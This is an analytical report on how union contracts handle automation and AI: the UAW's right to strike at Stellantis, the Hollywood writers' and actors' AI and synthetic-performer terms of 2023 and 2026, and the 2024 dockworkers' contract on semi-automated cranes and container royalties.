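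Strikes during a contract are illegal in Canada, but the Canada Labour Code, which covers banks, telecoms and other federally regulated employers, makes an exception for technological change. An employer must give the union 120 days' notice of a change likely to affect a significant number of employees. The union can then ask the labour board for permission to reopen bargaining, and if the talks fail it may be able to strike. Unions can bargain this protection away by agreeing to a contract that excludes the procedure and has its own terms for helping workers adjust.

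### The carmakers' 2023 contracts

General Motors and Chrysler workers accepted no-strike clauses running to 2015 as part of the government bailout (The Washington Times, 2009). In 2023, after a six-week strike against the three Detroit carmakers, the United Auto Workers (UAW) won the right to strike during the contract over plant closures and, in some cases, over broken investment promises (Michigan Public, 2024).

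Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler and Jeep, stopped production at its plant in Belvidere, Illinois, in February 2023 and laid off 1,350 people. The company had meant to close the plant for good, but agreed in the new contract to reopen it. By August 2024 it was delaying, and the union filed a grievance, whose text CBS News published. The grievance listed a parts distribution hub due in 2024, metal stamping due in 2025 and a midsize truck due in 2027, none of which would arrive on time.

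According to Fortune (2024), Stellantis replied that the union "cannot legally strike", because it had agreed to language that let the company change its investments and employment levels. Maite Tapia, who studies labour relations at Michigan State University, told ABC News' *UAW's rift with Stellantis raises fear* that contract language is often written to satisfy both sides. The union could show its members a clear promise to reopen Belvidere, and the company could accept that promise because a broad clause might excuse it from investing.

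The union could not strike at once because it first had to take the issue through the grievance process. In the meantime, it held rallies and filed unfair labour practice charges, and members at Belvidere voted by a large majority to authorise a strike, according to UAW Region 1. Stellantis's chief executive, Carlos Tavares, left that December. In January 2025 the company renewed its commitments, and the UAW (2025) announced that it had "successfully enforced its contract". In October 2025 Stellantis said it would spend more than $600m to reopen Belvidere in 2027 for two Jeep models and would build the truck in Toledo, Ohio, instead.

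The union got most of this without using its new right. It is uncertain how much the threat of a strike contributed, because Stellantis's American sales were falling, which gave its board other reasons to replace Tavares, and the incoming president was threatening tariffs on imported cars. A disputed right to strike was probably better than none, because the company had to weigh the chance that an arbitrator or a judge would side with the union.

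The right offers limited protection against automation because it covers plants and promised products, not the number of people who make them. Stellantis could reopen Belvidere with robots doing half of the old assembly work and keep its promise.

### When AI arrives in year two of a four-year contract

Suppose the call centre's union signs a four-year contract with an ordinary no-strike clause and nothing on AI. At the end of the second year, the firm installs the software and dismisses 240 workers. If each worker cost $50,000 a year and the software costs $10,000 a year for each job it takes over, the firm saves $9.6m a year, or $19.2m before the union is free to strike, less any severance.

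By the time the contract expires, a strike puts much less pressure on the firm. When the software arrived, 300 people could have stopped every call, but now 60 people can stop about a fifth of the work. The firm also has two years' savings to help it sit out a dispute.

The union still has some leverage in the meantime. It can demand bargaining over the layoffs where the law requires it, and it can search the contract for terms the rollout might break, such as seniority rules or a clause reserving certain work for members. If it finds one, it can ask a judge to stop the firm from going ahead until an arbitrator has ruled, as in the Lever Brothers case, though it can't count on getting the order. It can hold rallies and call for a boycott, unless it has signed those rights away too, as the supermarket union in *Boys Markets* had. The firm may also need its staff to help correct the software's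 mistakes in the first months, and the union could use that time to ask for retention pay or better severance. Officers would have to be careful, because an organised refusal to help could count as a slowdown.

A strike in breach of the contract would be risky even if the firm had broken the law. Federal law excuses strikes against serious unfair labour practices that undermine the contract, but Labor Notes warns that few arbitrators or courts have been willing to apply the exception. The 300 workers would risk losing their severance, and the union would risk its funds.

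A firm that already plans to replace its staff therefore does best to sign a long contract first and buy the software afterwards. A union can protect itself with a short contract or a clause that reopens bargaining when the firm introduces new technology, but it has to ask for these before it signs.

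## Hollywood's AI terms from 2023 to 2026

Hollywood's writers and actors bargained over AI at a better moment than the call centre's union did. Their contracts had run out, they were free to strike, and the studios could not yet replace them. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of sister unions that negotiate together, struck for 148 days from 2 May 2023. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, began a 118-day strike in July. Both bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. AI and streaming pay drew the most headlines in both disputes, according to The Nation's *The Settled Actors’ Strike Brings Hollywood Back Online*.

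### The writers' clauses of 2023

A studio pays more for a first draft than for a rewrite, and the first writer has the strongest claim to the screen credit and to residuals, the payments due for reruns and other later uses. Writers feared that studios would use a chatbot to write a poor script and then hire a person to fix it at the lower rewrite rate. Under the 2023 contract, an AI program is not a writer and its output is not literary or source material, so the studio has to treat the person who reworks an AI draft as the first writer, for both pay and credit.

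Studios must also tell writers when material the studio gives them came from AI. They cannot require a writer to use AI, though a writer may use it if the studio agrees.

None of this obliges a studio to hire a writer for a film. A company could shoot an unedited AI script, although it would struggle to own the result, because American law gives no copyright to material without a human author. Television writers got firmer protection from a part of the contract unrelated to AI. A studio that orders a season of 13 or more episodes must employ at least six writers, unless one person writes the whole season. Coal miners tried and failed to win similar minimum crews in 1966. The rule applies however good the software gets, but it helps writers only if the studio orders the season.

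The two sides did not resolve their disagreement over AI training. The guild reserved the right to argue that using its members' scripts to train AI breaks the contract or the law. Members ratified the deal by 8,435 votes to 90.

### The actors' clauses of 2023

The actors' terms run to about sixteen pages of SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), partly because a studio can copy a particular actor in several ways. The main way is to make a digital replica, a computer-made likeness or voice, with the actor's participation, usually by scanning. The studio must give 48 hours' notice of the scan, or notice at hiring if there is less time, and get the actor's separately signed consent. Scanning counts as paid work for most actors.

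The studio needs an actor's consent to a "reasonably specific description" of the use before it puts the actor's digital replica into new scenes. When it hires the actor, it cannot get consent to reuse the replica in other films, except for a planned set such as a trilogy. This restriction is sensible because actors have the least power to refuse when they are trying to get a part.

Pay for a replica depends on the days of work it replaces. If an actor works for one day and the replica plays scenes that would have taken four more, the studio owes five days' pay, plus residuals. The studio makes its own good-faith estimate of the number of days. Actors get nothing extra if their fee already covers the period or if they are on the highest flat-fee contracts, which from the second year start at $80,000 for a film.

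A studio may also build a replica of someone it has not hired, for instance from old footage. It needs that person's consent and must negotiate a price, for which the 2023 contract set no minimum. Parody, docudrama and other uses that the First Amendment protects need no consent.

Extras got the clearest job protection. Union terms cover a limited number of extras on each production each day, and the 2023 contract raised that number from 57 to 85 on feature films and from 22 to 25 in television. Studios may not use replicas to fill those places. For a film scene with a crowd of 300, a studio would have to hire 85 union extras and could generate the other 215. SAG-AFTRA projected that the higher numbers would create 10,700 more days of union work a year.

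The gaps were large, however:

- A studio may refuse to hire an actor who declines a scan. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, admits this and adds that studios did the same before the contract, only less openly.
- No consent was necessary for changes that leave a scene "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or for making an actor appear to speak a foreign language.
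- Arbitrators can award only money. An actor who finds her replica in a scene she never agreed to cannot use arbitration to get the scene cut.
- For a synthetic performer, an AI-generated figure that is not recognisable as any real actor, the studio only had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any".
- On past performances used to train such systems, the studios agreed to meet regularly and discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any".

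The phrase "if any" matters in the last two clauses, because it lets a studio bargain in good faith and offer nothing.

### The 2023 vote and the dissenters

The sharpest critic was Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI during the strike. She objected to any terms that accepted synthetic performers and warned that actors at auditions would now compete with every performer, living or dead, whose replica was for hire. Matthew Modine, a member of the union's national board, voted against the deal and equated consent with surrender.

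Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, defended the terms in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA's contract's AI language*. He argued that notice of synthetic performers and a right to bargain over them were valuable, and that members were far better off with the provisions than with any alternative.

SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 23.15%. The union had suspended the strike on 9 November and told members to go back to work while they and the board considered the deal. The writers had also gone back to work before their vote. Members who disliked the AI terms could therefore reject them only if they were willing to resume the strike.

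Bateman's warning was about other actors' jobs, which individual consent does little to protect. In May 2025, for example, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games, the publisher of the video game *Fortnite*, over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the game. The estate of James Earl Jones, the original voice, had agreed to it, but other actors who play Vader in games had no say. The union complained that the company had replaced union performers' work without giving notice or bargaining.

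### Writers in 2026: notice but no veto

In the next round of talks, the two sides reached a deal in three weeks, and the main issue was health insurance, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. Studios had ordered fewer shows and employed fewer writers since the strike, so contributions to the guild's health plan had fallen while medical costs kept rising. The plan had lost $122m of its reserves in two years.

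In their first proposal, the studios offered a large increase in contributions, worth a projected $280m over the contract. Writers accepted higher deductibles, a monthly premium for their own health cover for the first time, and a four-year contract instead of a three-year one. Most minimum rates rose by 1.5% in the first year. The guild also faced a strike by the staff of its western branch, which had begun in February.

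The short AI section continues the 2023 protections and now requires a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system to give the guild written notice, according to the WGA summary. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any pay for writers, but the company does not have to delay the licence, change it or pay anything. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes the duty as covering licences to third parties for public-facing systems, so a studio that trained its own private model on its scripts would probably not have to report it.

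The actors won an almost identical clause a few weeks later. It only entitles the union to learn about a sale and ask for a meeting, so AI CERTs, a training company's website, was wrong to call it "a practical veto against surprise dataset sales". TheWrap was closer in saying that the writers' guild "would be able to negotiate compensation", but this still overstates the clause, because the companies have promised only to talk.

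People close to the talks told TheWrap that the studios would not set a price for licences because none of them was about to sign one. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had just ended after OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. The studios' position is understandable for an employer, but accepting it is bad for the union. When a studio does sign a licence, the guild will have to ask for a share in the middle of a contract that runs until 1 May 2030, probably without the right to strike if it is unhappy with the response.

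Members ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to WGA (2026). About 3,800 fewer people voted than in 2023, and five times as many voted no.

### Actors in 2026: tighter rules on replicas

SAG-AFTRA and the studios negotiated from 9 February to 15 March, paused for the writers' talks, resumed on 27 April and settled on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes on replicas, most of which close gaps in the earlier text.

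| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from the film's own footage, without a scan | Unclear whether the rules for scanned actors applied | The same rules apply |
| Changes that stay within the "scripted" scene | No consent, and no definition of the script | Only a script the actor had by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| Replica of an actor the studio has not hired | Consent, at any agreed price | Consent, at least the day rate, and residuals where an actor would earn them |
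| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent | Consent, for productions that start filming from 1 July 2027 |
| Use during a strike | No specific rule | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Sale of a replica to another company | No specific rule | Seller stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer |
| Reason for a scan | None needed | An "articulable business reason", which the studio need not volunteer |

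The ban on replicas during strikes is probably the most useful of these for bargaining, because it stops studios from finishing a film with copies of striking actors. SAG-AFTRA's video game performers had won a similar right to suspend their consent after a strike that lasted from July 2024 to June 2025. The film ban doesn't cover synthetic performers or small alterations that need no consent. Strikes also usually begin after the contract containing the ban expires, when the union would have to rely on the general rule that an employer must keep the old terms until talks reach an impasse.

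Members ratified the contract with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, according to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 18% of eligible members voted yes, almost the same share as in 2023. The approval percentage rose mostly because opponents no longer voted or no longer objected.

### The "Tilly Tax" and the test that replaced it

In September 2025 a production company announced that talent agencies were interested in Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" it had created. Actors were furious. A proposal named after her would require a studio that used a synthetic performer to pay a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, two studio sources said this was a nonstarter because studios were not yet using synthetic performers and do not like setting terms for technology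 with no track record.

As a compromise, producers agreed in the 2026 contract that they "do not intend" to use what it calls a "Synthetic" in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the motion picture. They must also give notice and bargain on a set schedule. If a producer breaks these promises, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and these can exceed the actor's lost fee.

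Whether the tax or the 2026 terms would deter studios more depends on what arbitrators do. Suppose a role would cost $20,000 in actor's fees and a Synthetic would cost $2,000. With no rule, the studio saves $18,000. The tax would add $20,000 to the cost of the Synthetic, so the studio would know in advance that it would save nothing on the fee. Under the 2026 terms, the studio pays only if the union brings a case and wins. If the studio expects a one-in-four chance of that and an award equal to the fee, its expected penalty is $5,000 and the Synthetic still looks $13,000 cheaper. At those odds, the award would have to be $80,000 to match the tax.

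Andrew Rosen, a media analyst, takes the opposite view in The Medium's *Hollywood Just Drew a Line in the Sand on AI Actors* (2026). He considers the new test a higher bar than the tax, because the tax was based on the assumption that synthetic actors were coming and only charged for them, while the test makes human performers the rule. He has a point if studios take the promise seriously, since they may treat a fee as an ordinary production cost. He also thinks the real measure will be whether anyone uses the arbitration clause.

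### How a dispute over a synthetic performer would run

The rules on AI-generated performers, or "Synthetics", apply only if the figure is not recognisable as a real person, no human voices it, and no actor holds the part. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) explains that under the 2023 terms, a figure voiced by a human is not a Synthetic, and the 2026 definition keeps that condition. If a producer creates a hotel receptionist with AI and hires someone to voice it, the rules don't apply, even though the actor who would have played the receptionist on screen loses the work.

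If the receptionist counts as a Synthetic, the producer must notify the union and bargain. The producer must also show that the figure adds significant value compared with a human actor and with a digital replica of one. On the second comparison, Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities", so a producer who argues that a scene is dangerous will have to explain why a replica of a consenting, paid actor would not do. His example of a plausible case is a character who is an AI in the story.

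A producer has no such excuse for an ordinary hotel receptionist, and the real reason is likely to be cost. Insiders told TheWrap that the contract does not define "significant additional value". The union can argue that the value has to be to the film, and that a lower bill benefits only the producer. The producer can answer that the money saved paid for a better scene elsewhere. An arbitrator would have to decide between them without an agreed definition.

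If bargaining fails, the union files for arbitration and asks for damages. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around sets, locations and the rest of the cast. He believes the delay and the uncertainty about the award will deter most producers. That seems right for a small part, since hiring a day player is quicker than going through a month-long dispute. It is less convincing for a studio that plans to fill dozens of parts with Synthetics over several years and can afford one test case.

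The terms are weak on remedies. The agents' summary of the 2026 terms again mentions only damages, so a producer willing to pay could probably leave the receptionist in the film. The terms also don't set an amount for those damages. By contrast, SAG-AFTRA's video game contract sets damages for late pay, which grow if the company still fails to pay after notice, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. For a Synthetic, the union would have to persuade the arbitrator to award more than the actor's fee, with no set figure to start from. The first award would therefore affect other films, because every studio could use it to estimate the cost of doing the same.

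### What enforcement has shown so far

There is little public evidence that either union has enforced its 2023 AI clauses in film and television, partly because actors give consent in their individual contracts, arbitration is usually private, and the studios were still describing synthetic performers as hypothetical in 2026. If no studio has wanted to break a clause, that clause has not yet protected anyone, though it may have helped make studios cautious.

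Most disputes over AI training have taken place in court, with the employers as plaintiffs. In December 2024 the WGA's leaders urged the studios in a letter to sue technology companies that had used writers' work. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 to defend their own copyrights, and neither guild's contract entitles its members to a share of any damages. SAG-AFTRA told its members after the 2023 deal that it could return to the subject if courts and the copyright office found that training requires consent.

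The 2026 writers' contract puts money and people into enforcement. It adds arbitrators to the Los Angeles panel and five more in New York, and it funds joint audits by the three main guilds. The audits check residuals, not the use of AI. To monitor AI, the unions depend mostly on studios' reports at confidential meetings.

### How much of the job loss is due to AI

Work has fallen sharply in Hollywood since 2022. The WGA counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, down 42% (1,319 jobs) from the season before. That season included the strikes and followed a change of strategy at the streaming services, which had been losing money on new shows. The cable network FX counted about 600 scripted series in the United States in 2022 and 516 in 2023.

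AI can explain very little of that first decline. The studios cut their orders before AI systems could write a usable season of television or produce more than a few seconds of passable video. The number of shows also fell, whereas replacing writers with software would have left roughly as many shows with fewer people on each. And the 2023 contract had just set a minimum number of writers for many shows.

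The decline has slowed but not stopped. Production in Los Angeles was 3.3% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026). The site attributes the drop to studios moving work to Britain, Canada, Australia, Georgia and New York for lower costs and bigger subsidies. Some of those jobs stay within the American unions, so the Los Angeles figure overstates the unions' losses.

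AI's share of the job losses could be larger in 2026 than it was in 2023, particularly in dubbing, crowd scenes and visual effects, but nobody has separated it from the effects of subsidies, strikes and cancelled shows. It is therefore too early to credit the AI clauses with saving Hollywood jobs or to blame them for the losses. The contracts can set pay and headcount on a production but do not control how many productions are made, a limit similar to that of the miners' contracts.

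### A model for other unions?

Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, said the union's terms were "in the vanguard of what any industry wants to achieve", according to RedShark News. The union's leaders expect the test and the arbitration clause together to limit synthetic performers to a few edge cases.

A good deal of evidence supports them. Few American contracts require an employer to justify replacing a person with AI, and even fewer allow damages above the lost wage. By comparison, Microsoft promised the ZeniMax testers notice, bargaining over effects and a "goal". The writers' and actors' rules have also stayed in place through two rounds of bargaining, and the second round made them stricter without a strike.

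The terms have spread to neighbouring contracts. According to Jackson Lewis, the Directors Guild secured an employer-funded training programme and authority for directors over AI-generated footage. SAG-AFTRA's four-year television animation deal expanded AI protections (Lang (2026), *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*), and members ratified it in October (Ray (2026), *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). In November the union reached a tentative deal with Netflix, which has had its own contract since 2019 (Fuster (2026), *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*).

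Other unions would find many of Hollywood's AI terms hard to copy. An actor's face and voice are part of the product, and many states already let people control the commercial use of their likeness, so consent was a natural subject for bargaining. A call-centre worker has no comparable claim on the software that takes her calls, even if it was trained on recordings of her. The studios also bargain together, so one cannot easily undercut the others by refusing the terms, whereas most American employers bargain alone.

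The requirement to show that AI adds something a worker could not might transfer best to other industries. A union could write it into a contract for translators, illustrators or customer service staff. It would need a definition, a fixed minimum penalty and a rule that cost savings do not count. The actors appear to have won none of these.

The rules may also put studios at a disadvantage. Rosen points out that a Bollywood studio used AI to re-cut the 2013 hit *Raanjhanaa* over its lead actor's public objection and sold 35% of the available Tamil-language tickets in the month of release. He thinks American studios will struggle against competitors who need nobody's permission. If he is right, the terms could push some production abroad and so protect fewer American actors.

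### Or a sellout?

WSWS, which usually accuses union leaders of betrayal, calls the 2026 contracts a "coordinated betrayal". It is responding to a *Hollywood Reporter* article that attributed the quiet year to the shortage of work, the health plans' need for money and new people in the negotiations. WSWS sees hard times as a reason to fight rather than give way.

Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, which summarises an IndieWire analysis, notes that some members will see anything short of a ban on synthetic performers as a failure. TheWrap's reporter thinks no union could win a ban. Neither union struck in 2026, so nobody tested that view.

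The 2023 and 2026 rounds of bargaining do not fit well with the claim that union leaders betrayed their members. After 118 days on strike in 2023, the actors won notice of synthetic performers and a chance to bargain over payment, "if any". In 2026, without a strike, they won a test for when studios can use synthetic performers and a right to claim damages. If the leaders had been serving the studios, the terms would probably not have become stricter when members were applying less pressure. The 2023 strike may still have led to the 2026 gains, because it gave the studios reason to believe the union would strike again.

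WSWS has a stronger case about what the unions gave in return. The actors' minimums rise by 3% a year, compared with 7% in the first year of the 2023 contract. The studios proposed the four-year term to gain stability, and SAG-AFTRA agreed after they "made it worthwhile to members", according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the protections should hold as AI evolves. But an undefined phrase may not hold up until the middle of 2030, given how much the technology changed between the 2023 and 2026 contracts. Entertainment lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman is more hopeful that disputes over real projects will give the two sides something concrete to write into the next contract.

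In November, the World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA bureaucracy purges the rank-and-file* (2026) also reported that the union had removed hundreds of members over unpaid dues while work was scarce. Unions commonly drop members who stop paying, so this is weak evidence of collusion with studios. But some of the people who have lost the most work will have no vote on the next contract unless they can afford to rejoin.

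## The 2024 port strike and the automation terms that followed

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts bargained over cranes that some of them had worked with for years, whereas Hollywood's unions bargained over AI performers that the studios had hardly used. The dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), negotiates one master contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations from Maine to Texas. A strike over that contract can close most container ports on both coasts at once.

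The dispute was mainly about semi-automated rail-mounted gantry cranes, wide frames that run on rails above the container stacks in a port's yard. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, a crane travels some of its route by itself, and a worker watching a video feed then lifts or places the container. One worker can therefore serve several cranes, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, while a conventional yard has at least one operator per crane.

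### From "no semi-automation" to a settlement

The 2018 master contract already barred semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree to workforce protections and staffing levels". The union's president, Harold Daggett, wanted a stricter ban, and on the picket line he called for "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation" (Brice, 2024, *The dockworkers’ strike ends for now*).

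The employers thought Daggett was going back on earlier deals. Terminal operators said in *Reality Check* (LaRocco, 2025) that the union had agreed to the disputed equipment under previous contracts and that the equipment had never displaced anyone. The 2012 contract, which Daggett also negotiated, described new devices and automation as making the union "more competitive".

The strike began on 1 October 2024 and was the first along the whole coast since 1977. President Biden had promised not to use the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets a president ask a court to suspend a strike that threatens the national health or safety. After three days the two sides agreed to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, an increase of 62%, and the dockworkers went back to work. To leave time to negotiate the remaining issues, including automation, the two sides also extended the old contract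 to 15 January 2025, according to the filings listed under the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*.

In a message to members, the ILA acknowledged that some people might question stopping the strike once pay was settled, but said that strikes are a last resort and a hardship for families. Stopping was less risky than it may look, because the extension was short and the union could threaten a second strike in January.

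Talks resumed in November and broke down in the first week. The union said that management had first promised not to propose semi-automation and had then proposed it. USMX replied that the union wanted to restrict technology "that has existed in some of our ports for nearly two decades", according to FreightWaves' *ILA breaks off East Coast port contract talks*. The union also predicted that the employers would offer to meet its staffing proposals as a compromise, which it called a "ploy" to "establish semi-automation now and pave the way for full automation later".

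Two months later the union accepted a deal of roughly that kind. President-elect Trump had met Daggett in December and spoken out against port automation, which probably strengthened the union's bargaining position. The two sides met on 7 January and settled the next day. The deal would keep the ban on fully automated equipment but give ports more freedom to modernise if they hired workers as they did so, a person familiar with the talks told Fortune (2025). Members ratified the contract on 25 February with nearly 99% in favour (Fortune, 2025), and the two sides signed it on 11 March. It runs until 30 September 2030.

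Reports disagree about how many people the contract covers:

- Labor Notes put the number who struck at 20,000.
- FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* counted 24,000 employees who handle containers at 14 ports, and an earlier report by the same outlet gave 25,000 union members in container handling.
- Fortune and FreightWaves also used 45,000, Fortune for the strikers and FreightWaves for union container workers at "dozens" of ports.
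- The ILA claims upwards of 85,000 members, but that includes people on the Great Lakes, on rivers and in Puerto Rico, most of whom the contract does not cover.

The gap between 25,000 and 45,000 may come from counting smaller ports and people who work only occasional shifts, although none of these reports explains its figure.

### What the union asked for and what it got

The account of the union's demands about existing terminals and truck appointments comes from a terminal operator LaRocco interviewed, so it may be somewhat exaggerated. The terms come from USMX's *Master Contract*.

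| Subject | What the union wanted in late 2024 | What the contract provides |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated equipment | A ban | A ban, for equipment "devoid of human interaction" |
| New semi-automated yard cranes | A ban | Allowed, usually with at least one operator per crane |
| Existing cranes in Virginia and Bayonne | An end to operation without a person, or a worker for each crane | They keep their current staffing |
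| Cranes that load and unload ships | No automation | No remote operation |
| Truck appointments | A clerk to take bookings by phone | Truckers book online and clerks confirm the details and enter them in the terminal's system |
| Container royalties | Full payment | Full payment |

The contract freezes staffing on existing semi-automated cranes and applies the new minimum only to cranes that a port deploys after the signing. Before the text was public, Labor Notes reported a better deal for the union, in which employers would add one job per semi-automated crane even at terminals that already had them.

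### How an employer gets new equipment approved

An employer must complete a set procedure before it buys any equipment or software that the technology article covers:

1. It writes to a joint committee, with three members from each side, and to the affected local unions. The letter has to describe the equipment, its effects, the proposed staffing and any new work it would create.
2. The employer and the locals have 120 days to negotiate. During that time the employer can run a demonstration of up to 30 days, or as long as is "reasonably feasible".
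3. The committee's two chairs, one from each side, have 30 days to review a local agreement. If there is no agreement, the committee has 30 days to settle whatever is still open.
4. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The ruling is binding.

Without extensions, a fully contested case would take about seven months plus the hearing. Each agreement covers only one terminal, so a company that wants the same crane at a neighboring terminal has to start again. These rules could slow automation a good deal, especially if the locals use all the time they have. Minor technology that doesn't affect staffing, hours or job functions can skip the procedure if both chairs agree.

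The union can delay new equipment but, unlike the New York printers under their 1965 agreement, cannot veto it. The contract bars new technology until the two sides agree on staffing and protections "or upon completion" of the procedure. It does not state whether an arbitrator could refuse a machine, but the quoted words suggest that the arbitrator's main job would be to decide how many people work with it.

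When union leaders presented the deal in February 2025, Daggett's son Dennis, the executive vice-president, said new technology would not reduce staffing or hours, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. The contract's technology article does not explicitly promise this. It commits management to "protect" the workforce for the term of the contract, which is more open to dispute.

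Clerks have stricter protection. Employers may not use automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing to perform clerical work, and a clerk has to check every truck's details by eye, in real time, when it passes through the gate. But the same paragraph of the contract requires employers to submit to the joint committee any technology that affects clerks' jobs, such as software that reads container numbers. It is unclear how much AI a clerk could use before it would count as the employer using AI to do the work.

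Another clause covers work that technology would let an employer move out of the port area. The employer must keep that work in the area and give it to ILA members, so a company can't move crane operators to a cheaper office in another state. Together with the ban on remotely operated ship cranes, this protects the union's power to strike, because a company could not easily unload ships from a control room far from the picket line.

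### Penalties and the right to stop work

The international union can ask for an audit of any new technology that has completed the procedure. If the outside auditor finds a violation, the employer pays $10,000 a day into the port's container royalty fund. A full year of penalties would total $3.65m, about what 24 dockworkers would earn at $150,000 each, the top of the range LaRocco gives. A small terminal would probably comply quickly, but a large one that eliminated more than 24 jobs could choose to keep paying. The contract doesn't make clear whether the penalty starts on the day of the violation or the day the employer is notified.

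If an employer violates the article and refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, which is a more serious threat than the fine. The no-strike clause makes an exception for this. Few American unions have such a right over technology, and even the right to strike that the carworkers won in 2023 does not cover it.

### Why one worker per crane can still mean fewer jobs

The minimum of one operator per crane applies only while a terminal is serving both trucks at its gate and ships at its berth. When it is serving only ships, the locals negotiate the staffing, and both the international union and USMX must approve it. The contract sets no minimum when only the gate is open or when cranes reshuffle the stacks overnight.

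For example, a yard with 12 conventional cranes and one operator on each needs 192 hours of crane work a day if it works trucks and ships on one eight-hour shift and only ships on the next. If the terminal changes to 12 semi-automated cranes, the first shift still takes 96 hours. If the locals then agree to one worker for every four cranes on the second shift, that shift takes 24. The terminal has then cut the total by more than a third, to 120 hours, without breaching the contract. Some conventional yards have more than one operator per crane and would lose more hours.

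The union can prevent most of this loss if it insists on one operator per crane on the second shift too. Growth in trade may also offset some of the loss. The redevelopment of Norfolk International Terminals in Virginia, which began in 2018, raised the site's capacity by 46% without using more land. If the yard in the example handled 46% more containers and needed proportionally more crane hours, it would use about 175 hours a day, still below the original 192.

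The new rule is still a real gain compared with Bayonne. The operator of a new crane must control its vertical and horizontal movement when it loads or unloads ships or serves trucks, but may do so remotely. A busy terminal cannot assign that operator several cranes at once.

Land may also help explain why employers accepted the rule. In 2023 the Port of Virginia went ahead with an order for 36 automated stacking cranes at $150m, or about $4.2m each. If each crane let the port do without two workers at $150,000 a year, the savings on pay would cover its price in about 14 years, or sooner after subtracting the cost of a conventional crane. A port that needs to fit more containers on the same site has a reason to buy the cranes even if each one needs an operator. If that is why ports buy them, the staffing rule makes semi-automation more expensive but doesn't stop it.

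The employer who said that these cranes "never took away union jobs" also said that the Virginia and Bayonne terminals had been "built from the ground up", so nobody there lost an existing post. But both terminals would probably have hired more people if they had used conventional cranes.

### Container royalties

Longshoremen once loaded cargo piece by piece. Containers packed inland by other workers remove most of that work, and since 1960 employers have paid for the loss through container royalties, a charge on every ton arriving in containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack.

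A three-person arbitration board in New York set the first rates in November 1960. They ranged from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to $1 on ships with more than two hatches, or more than 40% of their space, fitted for containers. The board tied the rates to job losses by letting the union ask for more from October 1961 if containers began to eliminate substantially more work, and letting employers ask to pay less if they did not.

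The charges have multiplied since. Under the 2024 contract, shipping lines pay two royalties of $1 a ton each, dating from 1960 and 1977, that go to workers as extra cash. Two more, of $1 and $1.50 a ton, pay for health care. Smaller charges for other benefits and for container packing stations bring the total to $5.60 a ton. On a container with 15 tons of cargo that is $84, of which $30 goes towards the cash payments. The charge on Caribbean cargo is much lower at some Florida and Gulf ports, because the two sides accepted that the full charge made those ports uncompetitive. The original $1 has never risen with inflation, and consumer prices are now roughly ten times what they were in 1960.

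Earlier contracts let employers keep half of the money above a set tonnage. The new one returns all of it, which Labor Notes estimated could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports. The union collects dues on these payments too.

Royalties compensate dockworkers for lost work but do not preserve it. They also give the remaining workers a reason to accept machines that move more cargo. Each port divides its royalties among its eligible workers, so a worker's share grows when tonnage rises or the workforce shrinks. Much of the dockworkers' royalty money is paid to them by cheque while they are still working, whereas the coal miners' royalty went into a welfare fund.

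### The cranes at Norfolk

In April 2025, a month after the signing, ILA members found new semi-automated cranes going up at Norfolk. The union says nobody had notified it, and it filed grievances against Virginia International Terminals, the company that runs the docks. The company said it could not comply because the Virginia Port Authority, not the company, was buying and installing the cranes, according to WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia, CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025).

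The port authority is a state agency, and Virginia does not allow state agencies to bargain with unions. The authority set up the company to bargain for it, and the company is a member of USMX. The authority therefore chooses the equipment but has not signed the contract that limits its choice.

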